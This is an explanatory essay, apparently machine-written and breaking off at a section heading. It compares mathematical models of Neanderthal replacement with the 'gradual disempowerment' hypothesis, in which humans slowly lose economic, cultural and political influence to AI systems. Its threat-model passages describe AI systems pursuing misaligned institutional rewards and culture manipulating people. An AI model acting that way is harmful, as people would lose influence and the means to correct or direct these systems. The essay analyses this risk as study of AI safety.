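# Models of Neanderthal replacement and what they imply for gradual human disempowerment by AI

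## Neanderthal disappearance and gradual disempowerment: the two cases

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. By then *Homo sapiens*, the species of everyone alive today, had been spreading through the same regions for thousands of years. Nobody has established why the Neanderthals disappeared. Several leading accounts require only gradual replacement, in which one population takes another's place over many generations without a massacre, catastrophe or other single decisive event.

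Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly, and in effect irreversibly, lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human roles, without anyone having to organise a seizure of power. In both this scenario and the Neanderthals' disappearance, residents lose ground to newcomers in small steps, and nobody needs to decide that they should. How much more the two cases have in common depends on which account of the Neanderthals is right and on what exactly people would lose to AI.

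### Who the Neanderthals were

In 1856 quarry workers at Feldhofer Cave, in Germany's Neander Valley, uncovered a skullcap and parts of a skeleton. Similar fossils had already been found in Belgium and Gibraltar, but this was the first skeleton that scientists recognised as an extinct kind of human (Nowell, *Rethinking Neandertals*, 2023). In 1864 it became the reference specimen for *Homo neanderthalensis*. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* last shared an ancestor between 770,000 and 550,000 years ago. Our line then evolved in Africa and the Neanderthal line in Europe. The earliest population that geneticists connect with the Neanderthal line lived about 430,000 years ago at Sima de los Huesos in Spain. At its widest, the Neanderthal range ran from northwestern Europe through the Levant and Central Asia to southern Siberia.

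Excavations over the past few decades have shown that Neanderthals were more capable than the old picture of a dim brute suggested. They killed and butchered adult elephants, twisted plant fibre into three-ply cord, soaked and pounded lentils before cooking them, and made glue by heating birch bark underground with little air. Some buried their dead. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal demise*, compared the archaeological records of Neanderthals and of the *Homo sapiens* who lived at the same time, and found too little difference to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by inferiority. But their review covers only archaeological evidence, and differences in memory or social habits might leave little trace in it. According to Nowell, researchers are still divided on Neanderthal cognition, but there is more agreement that Neanderthals' capacity for language resembled ours.

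The Neanderthal population was also small. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, assume that it was only a few thousand, 10 to 100 times smaller than that of *Homo sapiens*. Such figures need care because published estimates mix headcounts with effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the rate observed in the real one. Effective size is usually far below the headcount, because some people have no children and population numbers rise and crash. When it is small, luck in who reproduces can outweigh mild natural selection, and the population keeps slightly harmful gene variants that a larger one would lose. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, describe Neanderthals as having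 had a much lower effective size than modern humans and weaker selection against harmful variants.

### The disappearance and the overlap

Most researchers think Neanderthals finally disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. They disappeared from some regions earlier. In the Levant, the last Neanderthals lived about 52,000 years ago, according to the dates Nowell cites.

How long the two populations overlapped depends a good deal on the size of the region considered. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) gives an overlap for Europe as a whole of 5,000 to 6,000 years, based on recent fossil finds, and possibly 14,000 or more. The larger figure depends on one site, Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France, where excavators found a child's tooth in a layer between 58,000 and 51,000 years old and attributed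 it to *Homo sapiens*. France then has no sign of *Homo sapiens* for about 12,000 years after that layer. The overlap across the continent is therefore a poor measure of how long the two populations lived near each other.

Djakovic and colleagues tried to date the overlap more precisely for one region, France and northern Spain. Archaeologists almost never find the first or last member of a population, so the oldest and youngest known finds understate how long it was there. The team therefore used optimal linear estimation, a method from palaeontology and conservation science that uses the spacing in time between known finds to estimate how far the true beginning or end lies beyond them. From 66 radiocarbon dates at 18 sites, they estimated that the stone-tool tradition of the incoming *Homo sapiens* began 1,400 to 2,200 years before the last Neanderthals, as judged from directly dated bones,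 and 2,400 to 2,900 years before the end of the tool tradition that most archaeologists credit to Neanderthals. Across both estimates, the overlap lasted roughly 50 to 115 generations, at 25 to 30 years per generation.

Elsewhere, estimates of how long the two populations overlapped vary widely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) gives at least 3,300 years for the upper Danube and hardly any overlap for northern Europe. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* (2022) reports at least 400 years in one climatic zone. In the warmest zone, in the far south, its dates would allow 5,000 years or more, but only if Neanderthal toolmakers survived there until about 35,000 to 33,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the usual date for their disappearance. Much of this evidence relies on using tools to identify who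 made them, and specialists dispute both the attributions and the dates. Even if an overlap were firmly established, it would not show that the two populations met.

We know that Neanderthals and modern humans met because living people carry Neanderthal DNA. It makes up one to two per cent of the DNA of people of non-African descent, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024). In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) traced Neanderthal segments through more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and attributed the vast majority to a single shared period of mixing about 47,000 years ago. African populations carry some Neanderthal DNA as well; Nowell notes that geneticists have found it in every modern population they have studied. This lasting entry of genes from one population into another through interbreeding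 is called introgression. It requires more than the birth of a child of mixed parentage, because the child's descendants must keep passing the foreign genes on within the receiving population.

Some of the *Homo sapiens* populations that reached Neanderthal Europe also seem to have died out. Sümer and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, sequenced six *Homo sapiens* individuals from Ranis in Germany who lived about 80 generations after their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. They belonged to an isolated population of only a few hundred people per generation, as did a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* (2021) had already shown that her population apparently left no descendants among later Europeans or Asians.

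### The families of explanation

Two more terms from biology come up in nearly every account. Fitness is success in surviving and reproducing, and need not depend on strength or intelligence. If every 100 adults in one population leave 100 children who reach adulthood, and every 100 in its neighbour leave 102, the neighbour has a fitness advantage of two per cent per generation, which nobody alive at the time would notice. Carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can sustain. For Ice Age hunters, it depended heavily on how many grazing animals the land could feed. When two populations live off the same herds in a region at carrying capacity, growth in one leaves less food for the other.

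Amadei and colleagues sort the explanations into demographic, environmental, competitive and admixture hypotheses. The demographic group is worth splitting, since pressure from arriving migrants and decline from within are different processes. That gives five families:

- Competition: *Homo sapiens* used the same food and territory as the Neanderthals and used them better, whether through hunting methods, a broader diet or social organisation, and so crowded them out.
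- Migration and chance: neither population had any advantage, but *Homo sapiens* kept arriving from a much larger population, and random local extinctions gradually handed them every territory.
- Small-population decline: Neanderthal groups were so small and scattered that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck in births and deaths could have finished them with no newcomers present.
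- Climate or disease: sharp climatic swings, or pathogens that *Homo sapiens* brought with them, struck a population that could not recover.
- Absorption: Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens* until their descendants belonged to the newcomers' population and no separate one remained.

These explanations are compatible, and many researchers favour a combination. The genetic evidence has not settled which explanation or combination is right. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) infer from maternal DNA that effective population size fell steeply between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago, while Bossoms Mesa and colleagues find no build-up of harmful mutations over time.

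The families of models differ in what they imply about newcomers in general. If competition caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, a small advantage may be enough for newcomers to replace a resident population. If migration caused it, newcomers need no advantage, as long as enough of them arrive. If the Neanderthals were already dying out, we can infer little about newcomers from their disappearance.

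### The disempowerment argument

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns either deliberate misuse or an AI system that abruptly turns on its makers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that needs neither, nor any sudden jump in what AI can do. They use "alignment" in a broad sense, for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply it to economies and governments as well as to software. Their argument has six claims:

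1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems shape the human future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing about them guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them aligned. One is explicit action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' reliance on human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.
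3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do and push the outcomes further in that direction.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for example, and the regulation into more economic power.
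6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

The first two of the six claims describe the present and can be checked against data. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, so the economy runs largely on human work and human purchases. The remaining claims concern what would happen if it stopped doing so, which these figures cannot show. Critics dispute several of these later claims, especially that people would be displaced at all and that they would let it happen.

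### Implicit alignment

The argument rests mainly on the second half of claim two, that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. Their example is a cup of coffee, which anyone with a little money can reliably buy in a rich country. The many farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas who supply it work mostly for their own reasons, and hardly any of them are thinking of the customer's happiness. They supply the coffee because the customer can pay for it, and the customer can pay mainly because someone pays for the customer's own work.

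If AI systems did the customer's job, and everyone else's, more cheaply, the farms and shipping could run as well as before, or better. But the customer would no longer earn wages. Unless they had other income, such as returns on capital or payments from the state, producers would have no commercial reason to keep supplying them with coffee, even though nobody had turned against coffee drinkers.

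The same reasoning applies to governments. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and rulers who need people must offer them something. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil revenue or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. These states are the nearest thing to real-world evidence for implicit alignment, and they show the effect of weakening one tie between a government and its people. They are only a partial test, because even an oil-funded autocracy needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, while the hypothesis is about a state that does not need them. The tie is looser still for culture. Beliefs and customs spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such an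 ideology in circulation themselves.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may remain comfortable or even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
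|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on capital income or state payments, but labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and AI systems make more of the decisions | AI uses bid away land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art and custom flourish at the margin, while most of what people read and watch comes from AI systems | Culture moves beyond what people can follow, or manipulates them for ends that are not theirs |
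| States | Elections continue and services may improve, but officials lean on AI to draft and apply the law, and citizens lose leverage | Governments no longer need their citizens, treat them as a risk to manage, and may rule through laws that people cannot understand |

The relative form is harder to notice because GDP and living standards could both rise while it happened. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. They compare human culture under relative disempowerment with the Indigenous cultures of North America today, which in some ways have more means of expression than ever but little influence in the states around them.

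### What the comparison asks

The Indigenous comparison shows that a population can lose influence without ceasing to exist. The Neanderthals did cease to exist as a population, so a model of their disappearance has to explain how a number of people, or a share of territory or genes, went to zero. In gradual disempowerment, the human population stays alive throughout and might even grow, while its share of influence over what economies produce, what states do and what culture carries forward shrinks. Loss of influence and extinction would coincide only at the far end of absolute disempowerment, where Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction plausible.

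The difference also affects what it takes to show that each loss is irreversible. The Neanderthals' loss is permanent because a population that has ended cannot recover. People who have lost influence still exist and can try to win it back, so the claim that disempowerment is irreversible needs further argument.

Models of Neanderthal replacement therefore cannot be applied to AI unchanged. Each model works only under certain conditions, such as two populations depending on the same limited resources, newcomers continuing to arrive from a larger source, or the groups being able to interbreed. We need to ask which of those conditions would hold if the newcomers were AI systems and human influence were at stake.

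## Replacement through a small competitive advantage

In a competition account, *Homo sapiens* needed only slightly higher fitness than the Neanderthals, as long as the difference lasted. The fitness gap is the size of that difference per generation. Even a small gap compounds, and simple arithmetic shows how long it would take to replace a population. Whether the Neanderthals would disappear or only become fewer depends on how much the two populations relied on the same resources.

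### How long a small gap takes

Suppose that newcomers start as one person in a hundred, a ratio of 1 newcomer to 99 residents, and that this ratio grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, where s is the fitness gap. After g generations the ratio is (1/99) × (1 + s)^g. We can treat the replacement as complete when the ratio has reversed, to 99 newcomers for every resident. By then it has grown by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which takes

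g = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

generations, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(9,801) is about 9.19. The table assumes generations of 25 years.

| Fitness gap per generation | Generations, from 1% to 99% newcomers | Years, from 1% to 99% | Years, from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 | 11,000 |
| 2% | 464 | 11,600 | 5,500 |
| 5% | 188 | 4,700 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

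The last column is there because replacement is slow and hard to see near its start and end. With a gap of five per cent, newcomers who start at one per cent of the population are still below ten per cent after 1,200 years. Archaeologists with a handful of sites per thousand years could easily miss them.

If newcomers went from one per cent of Europe's population to 99 during an overlap of 5,000 to 6,000 years, the gap would have to be four to five per cent. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) uses a longer period of contact, about 10,000 years, which would require a gap of only 2.3 per cent. But the formula describes one mixed population, and the continental overlap includes the time that newcomers took to cross the continent. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano,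 Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that modern humans advanced by 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year. At that pace, they would have taken 4,000 to 5,000 years to cover 2,000 kilometres, so replacement in any one valley may have been much quicker than the continental figure suggests.

The regional estimate for France and northern Spain, 1,400 to 2,900 years, is therefore the fairer test. Replacement within that time requires a gap of 8 to 18 per cent on the stricter definition, or 4 to 8 per cent if the archaeological record shows only the middle of the process, from 10 to 90 per cent replacement. A gap of one per cent would act too slowly to fit any of these estimates of the overlap, except perhaps the longest and most doubtful, unless something else was working against the Neanderthals.

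A gap of five per cent is still small. In a band with 25 adults, it amounts to roughly one extra child per generation who survives to adulthood. Shultz and colleagues point out that a small net difference could be the sum of hundreds of minute genetic effects, which archaeologists would have little hope of finding. That makes the hypothesis compatible with the similar archaeological records that Villa and Roebroeks described, but also difficult to refute. Evidence on whether *Homo sapiens* did have an advantage has to come from elsewhere.

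### Chance and the frontier

The formula leaves out luck and assumes that everyone competes with everyone. To remove both simplifications, Shultz and colleagues simulated 100 bands in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands at one end and 50 modern ones at the other. In each time step, every band had a one per cent chance of dying out, and a copy of a neighbouring band then took its place. Where the two populations met, both neighbours competed for the vacant position, and the modern band won with a probability set in advance.

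The two populations were equally likely to take over the whole line when the probability was 0.5. The favoured population usually took over at 0.51 and almost always did at 0.52. These advantages are larger than they look, since odds of 0.51 to 0.49 amount to a gap of about four per cent on the scale used in the table, and odds of 0.52 to 0.48 to a gap of about eight per cent. Still, a modest advantage was enough to make the direction of replacement predictable.

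The advantage did much less to speed up replacement. With a winning probability of 0.55, a gap of 22 per cent, replacement took about 50,000 time steps, compared with about 250,000 with no advantage. Shultz and colleagues matched each of these runs to 10,000 years of real time. On that scale, a band lasted about 20 years with the advantage but only four without it, which is too short for a child to grow up. They concluded that chance alone was too slow to have replaced the Neanderthals.

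The same reasoning counts against very small advantages. The model's rules imply that replacement with a gap of four per cent takes about 190,000 steps, only a quarter fewer than by pure chance, which implies a band lifetime of about five years. It takes this long because bands compete only at a single frontier, which shifts one place at a time, so most newcomers gain nothing from their advantage until the frontier moves. In the formula, every newcomer competes from the start and the gains compound. Ice Age Europe, with scattered groups and several routes through it, was somewhere between the two. A gap of a few per cent could have replaced the Neanderthals in time only if the populations were fairly well mixed geographically.

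### Zubrow's two per cent

Writers often cite a 1989 model by the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow for the claim that two per cent higher mortality would have driven the Neanderthals extinct within about 1,000 years, which is faster than anything in the table. According to Roberts and Bricher's 2018 review of the mathematical models, *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, Zubrow ran the 1989 model more than 300 times, varying the starting populations, their growth rates, the strength of competition and the chance that the two groups met. Extinction almost always came between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact. The review attributes the two per cent figure to a second model, from 2000, which added age structure, fertility and mortality. That model gave extinction times of 1,000 to 7,500 years, so the often-cited 1,000 years is the fastest end of its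 range.

Even the slow end is shorter than the 11,600 years that the formula gives for a two per cent gap. Zubrow did not publish the equations, so nobody can trace the difference exactly, but much of it probably comes from disadvantages that the models added to the two per cent gap. In the 1989 model, contact with *Homo sapiens* always harmed the Neanderthals, and the later model also included direct interaction.

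A difference in mortality also has to be converted into a fitness gap per generation, and the result depends heavily on whether the difference is per year or per generation. If two extra people in every hundred died each year, the losses would accumulate over childhood, and only about 70 per cent as many children would reach the age of 18. With a gap that large, the formula would give replacement in about 600 years. If the two per cent applied once per generation, the formula's figure of 11,600 years would hold.

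Finally, the formula tracks each population's share of the total, but extinction depends on absolute numbers. A population that fails to replace itself shrinks whether or not another is growing, and modellers usually declare it extinct before the last person dies. Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, simulated Neanderthals with no *Homo sapiens* in the model, starting with 35,000 women and counting the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. Lowering infant survival by one per cent brought the population to that threshold in almost 6,000 years, about a quarter of the time the formula gives for a one per cent gap. The threshold explains most of the difference, since a sevenfold fall in numbers takes far fewer generations than a 9,801-fold change in a ratio.

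### When competition ends in exclusion

The replacement-time formula assumes that the gap stays the same however rare the residents become. Often it would not. As residents dwindle, those who are left have more of their preferred food and shelter to themselves, and their numbers may stop falling. To find out when this happens, ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations, which follow the sizes of two competing populations. With N₁ for the number of residents and N₂ for the number of newcomers, they are:

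dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁)/K₂]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the populations change. Each r is a population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and each K is its carrying capacity when it is alone. The competition coefficient b₁₂ measures how much one newcomer reduces the residents' growth, relative to one additional resident. If it is 0.5, two newcomers reduce that growth as much as one additional resident would. The coefficient b₂₁ measures the residents' effect on the newcomers in the same way.

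The outcome depends on how each population fares when it is rare. When residents fill the region, their number is K₁, and a few arriving newcomers feel competition equal to b₂₁K₁ of their own kind. They can increase only if K₂ is larger than that. In the reverse case, a few remaining residents among K₂ newcomers can recover only if K₁ is larger than b₁₂K₂. This gives four possible outcomes:

- If K₂ > b₂₁K₁ and K₁ > b₁₂K₂, each population can recover from low numbers, and they coexist.
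- If K₂ > b₂₁K₁ but K₁ < b₁₂K₂, the newcomers eliminate the residents.
- If K₂ < b₂₁K₁ but K₁ > b₁₂K₂, the residents keep the newcomers out.
- If K₂ < b₂₁K₁ and K₁ < b₁₂K₂, neither can break into territory that the other has filled, and the starting numbers decide which survives.

For a case of coexistence, let a region support 1,000 residents or 1,200 newcomers, and let both competition coefficients be 0.5. The newcomers can invade, because 1,200 is more than 0.5 × 1,000, and the residents can hold on, because 1,000 is more than 0.5 × 1,200. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the numbers at which the populations settle:

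N₁ = (K₁ − b₁₂K₂)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁) = (1,000 − 600)/0.75 ≈ 533

N₂ = (K₂ − b₂₁K₁)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁) = (1,200 − 500)/0.75 ≈ 933

The residents lose nearly half their number and then stop declining.

If both competition coefficients are 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the newcomers exclude the residents. The newcomers can still invade, because their carrying capacity of 1,200 is more than 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. But the residents now need a carrying capacity above 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 to persist, and theirs is 1,000. They decline to zero, and the newcomers settle at 1,200. The newcomers' advantage in carrying capacity is the same as before, but the residents now die out because the two populations need more of the same things.

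The smaller the advantage, the more complete the overlap has to be for replacement to occur. Suppose the region could support 1,020 newcomers, two per cent more than its capacity of 1,000 residents. With competition coefficients of 0.9, about 430 residents survive alongside about 630 newcomers. To eliminate the residents, the newcomers' effect on them would have to exceed 0.98, which is almost as strong as the residents' effect on one another. Population growth rates do not appear in these conditions. In this model, breeding faster brings the final state sooner, but it cannot eliminate the residents unless the newcomers also have an advantage in carrying capacity or competition.

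In ecology, competitive exclusion is the elimination of one of two populations that depend on the same limiting resources. The idea is often credited to the biologist Georgii Gause. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) applies it to the Neanderthals, stating that two species cannot coexist if they occupy the same niche, or way of making a living, in a homogeneous environment. The populations need not be separate species. Roberts and Bricher note that the ecologist Garrett Hardin required only that the populations did not interbreed, and their own version allows a low level of interbreeding.

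Researchers still use the equations to study prehistory. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits an adapted version to archaeological data from three regions that farming spread into. Most modellers of Neanderthal replacement have had to assume the parameters, because nobody can measure a competition coefficient from bones and stone tools.

### Flores's difference in death rates

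Flores (1998), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, built one of the earliest models of this kind. In it the two populations have the same birth rate, which falls as the region fills up, and differ only in how fast their members die:

dN/dt = N(F − β)

dC/dt = C(F − qβ)

F = α − δ(N + C)

N is the number of Neanderthals and C is the number of early modern humans. Both groups have the same birth rate, F, where α is its value in an empty region and δ is the strength of crowding. The Neanderthal death rate is β, and q measures how similar the two groups' death rates are. If q is 1, the rates are identical, and if q is 0.99, the early modern human rate is one per cent lower.

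Crowding depends on N + C, so each newcomer adds as much to it as each Neanderthal does. In Lotka–Volterra terms, both competition coefficients equal 1. The newcomers' lower death rate lets them sustain a slightly larger population, so any value of q below 1 leads to the Neanderthals' exclusion. The Neanderthals still died out when Flores added a steady flow of immigrants, and then newcomers who spread gradually through space. Flores assumed complete overlap from the outset, and exclusion follows from that assumption, so the result is not evidence that the overlap was complete.

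The more informative part is the estimate of how small the difference could have been. Dividing one population by the other removes the crowding term and leaves

N/C = A × e^(−β(1 − q)t)

where A is the starting ratio and t the time in years. Flores took 1/[β(1 − q)] as the time to extinction and set it to between 5,000 and 10,000 years. With average lifetimes of 30 to 40 years, q comes out between 0.992 and 0.997. That would mean a difference in death rates of less than one per cent, which is far smaller than the gaps in the table.

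The estimate is too small. Flores's "extinction time" is only the time in which the ratio of Neanderthals to newcomers falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. If Neanderthals start out ahead by 99 to 1, they are still ahead by about 36 to 1 after that time. Going from 99:1 to 1:99 takes 9.2 times as long, or 46,000 to 92,000 years. For the whole change to take 5,000 to 10,000 years, the newcomers' death rate would have to be about three to seven per cent lower than the Neanderthals', which agrees reasonably well with the replacement-time formula. Roberts and Bricher repeat the shorter timescale in their review. The claim that less than one per cent was enough is therefore wrong, but Flores's general point holds, because a difference of a few per cent is still modest.

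### When culture and numbers reinforce each other

Flores treated the advantage as fixed, but Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, let it change with population size. They added a variable to the Lotka–Volterra equations for each population's level of culture, which is roughly the number and sophistication of its tools. A larger population is more likely to produce innovations, which raise its level of culture. Once culture passes a certain level, the carrying capacity jumps and the population can grow further.

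With this feedback, a population without competitors has two stable states, small with simple culture or large with elaborate culture. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an encounter. Suppose a region can support 400 people with simple culture or 1,000 with elaborate culture, and maintaining the elaborate culture takes at least 500 people. The 400 residents have the simple culture. Fifty newcomers arrive with the elaborate culture, and both competition coefficients are 0.7.

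While their culture lasts, the newcomers have a carrying capacity of 1,000, well above the 280 they need to invade. The residents would need a carrying capacity above 700 to persist, but theirs is 400. So the newcomers grow and the residents shrink. But the newcomers start with 50 people, too few to maintain their culture indefinitely, and it begins to erode as soon as they arrive. If they pass 500 before they lose it, they stay in the large condition and the residents disappear. If they lose it first, their carrying capacity drops to 400, the same as the residents', and the two populations coexist at about 235 each.

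Below some starting number, the newcomers will therefore usually lose their skills before their population grows enough to sustain them. This explains the findings that Roberts and Bricher report from Gilpin and colleagues. Neanderthal extinction was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, when modern humans were much better learners, or when a lead in culture made the newcomers stronger competitors, which in turn increased their lead. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, adapted from the journal's press release, adds that this feedback lowered the minimum number of newcomers required.

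Past that threshold, newcomers need neither larger numbers at the start nor better brains. Marcus Feldman, who led the research, suggested in Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that the replacement did not necessarily involve a genetic change in the human brain. The later version by Wakano and colleagues gives both populations identical learning ability, growth rates and carrying capacities. It replaces the level of culture with the number of people who have a useful skill, which children copy from a randomly chosen member of their own population and which people can also forget or invent. One population can still displace the other if it happens to arrive in the large, skilled condition while the other is in the small one.

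Wakano and colleagues also let the populations spread across a landscape, which can produce two waves of newcomers. In the first, a sparse population with few skilled members can move in among the residents because the two populations compete only weakly. A second wave of denser, more skilled newcomers may then drive the residents out. The first wave would leave few traces for archaeologists. The two populations could live in the same regions for a long time unless their niches were almost identical.

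The weak point of these models is their assumption that population size and culture are linked. Wakano and colleagues acknowledge that among recent hunter-gatherers, population size does not predict the number of tool types. They reply that the groups studied may all be in the same one of the two conditions, so no pattern would show. That is possible, but it means that the most obvious test cannot count against the model. And although the newcomers in these models can be few, their advantage is not necessarily small. In the example above, elaborate culture multiplies the carrying capacity by two and a half. The models show how a difference that began as an accident of history could become large, whereas Flores claims that a difference could remain tiny and still be decisive.

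### What the mechanism needs

For a small advantage to end in the disappearance of the residents, three conditions have to hold:

1. The two populations depend on the same limiting resources. If the advantage is only a few per cent, the overlap must be nearly complete. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches. Studies of bone chemistry, which Roberts and Bricher review, point the same way, with both populations living mainly on large herbivores, though modern humans ate more fish. Other researchers place Neanderthals in woodland and modern humans more in open country, which would have weakened the competition. Similar niches are also not identical ones, and with an advantage of two per cent even a modest difference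 in diet could have let the residents survive.

2. The gap persists. At five per cent, it has to favour the newcomers on average for almost 200 generations, through large swings in climate. It also has to survive contact. If residents can copy whatever gives the newcomers their edge, the gap narrows and may close before the replacement is complete. Wakano and colleagues leave such borrowing out of their model, along with interbreeding, and say that archaeologists do not know whether it happened.

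3. The residents have no refuge or separate niche. A region that newcomers cannot use, or a food that they leave alone, puts a floor under the residents' numbers. Southern Iberia, with its disputed late dates, is the main candidate. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) has Neanderthals surviving there until about 36,000 years ago, in country that *Homo sapiens* had not yet settled. Roberts and Bricher cite a re-dating of Iberian sites that found no reliable evidence of them in the south after 42,000 years ago. If the later date is right, the refuge delayed the end by several thousand years and failed once the newcomers could live there too.

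## Replacement through migration, chance and small numbers

Two of the explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance do not require the newcomers to have been superior. Replacement by migration and chance can eliminate even a healthy resident population if there are many newcomers. Small-population decline can happen with or without newcomers, but only if the resident population is already fragile.

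### Chance without migration

In a neutral model, neither population has an advantage. For example, a region might have 100 territories, each supporting one band, with Neanderthals holding 90 and newcomers ten. Now and then a band dies out, and an offshoot of one of the other 99, picked at random, takes its place.

The newcomers gain a territory when a Neanderthal band dies out and a newcomer band fills the gap, which has a probability of 90/100 × 10/99, or about nine per cent. They lose one with the same probability, 10/100 × 90/99. Gains and losses stay equally likely however many territories each population holds, so the newcomers' holdings rise and fall with no tendency in either direction, a process biologists call drift, until one population has all 100 territories.

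Since gains and losses balance, the newcomers' average holding over many repetitions stays at ten. Drift eventually eliminates one population, so every repetition ends with the newcomers holding either zero or 100, and the average can only be ten if they end up with everything in one repetition out of ten. In general, a group's chance of being the only one left equals its starting share, so drift favours the population that starts out larger. A single newcomer band among 99 Neanderthal bands has a one per cent chance. As Shultz and colleagues point out, newcomers would have to start with 70 per cent of the bands to have a 70 per cent chance.

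### What one-way migration changes

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) added a second region to this model. Europe and the Levant start full of Neanderthal bands, and Africa starts full of *Homo sapiens* bands. When a band dies out, an offshoot of another band in the same region usually replaces it. Occasionally an offshoot of an African band arrives in Europe and joins the candidates for a vacant territory, dying out if it does not get it. The two populations do not interbreed, and a band's prospects do not depend on which population it belongs to.

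Migration rules out a permanent Neanderthal victory, so the newcomers are certain to take over eventually, even if migrants are rare and Africa's population is no larger than Europe's. If the newcomers lose their last European territory, more will arrive and try again, but nobody can replace the Neanderthals once they lose theirs.

How long replacement takes depends on how often bands arrive and how often territories change hands. With 100 territories in Europe, an arriving band has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the vacant one. A band that gets it has a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually hold all the rest. So it takes about 10,000 arrivals, on average, to produce one that succeeds. In Kolodny and Feldman's standard runs, one band arrives for every ten local extinctions, so each territory changes hands about 1,000 times before then. That takes 25,000 years if territories change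 hands once a generation, but half a million years if they do so every 500 years. More frequent arrivals shorten the time, but even with one arrival for every vacancy, the model's rules imply that each territory changes hands about 160 times, which takes roughly 80,000 years at the slower rate.

A long wait is compatible with the model, because *Homo sapiens* had reached the Levant by about 120,000 years ago. We should also expect failed attempts before the successful one, and the early *Homo sapiens* groups in Europe that left no descendants fit this. However, these groups are weak evidence for the model, since small founding groups would often fail under any model.

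Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. If bands in both regions are equally likely to send out migrants, the population from the larger region has an advantage greater than the ratio of the regions' sizes. Suppose Africa has twice as many bands as Europe. It then sends out twice as many migrants, and a *Homo sapiens* lineage that settles in Europe has half as many territories to take over as a Neanderthal lineage in Africa would. The two effects multiply, so the odds favour *Homo sapiens* by nearly four to one. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, Neanderthal bands had to be 100 times as likely as *Homo sapiens* bands to send out migrants for Neanderthals to have an even chance of replacing *Homo sapiens*.

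Kolodny and Feldman deny that their scenario is "population swamping", because it involves a few small bands rather than a large influx of people. But swamping in a broad sense can happen slowly, whatever the size of each arriving group, if residents become a shrinking share of the population because newcomers keep arriving or multiplying in larger numbers. Amadei and colleagues model a similar process with interbreeding, in which repeated small immigrations dilute the residents' genes.

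### Whether chance was fast enough

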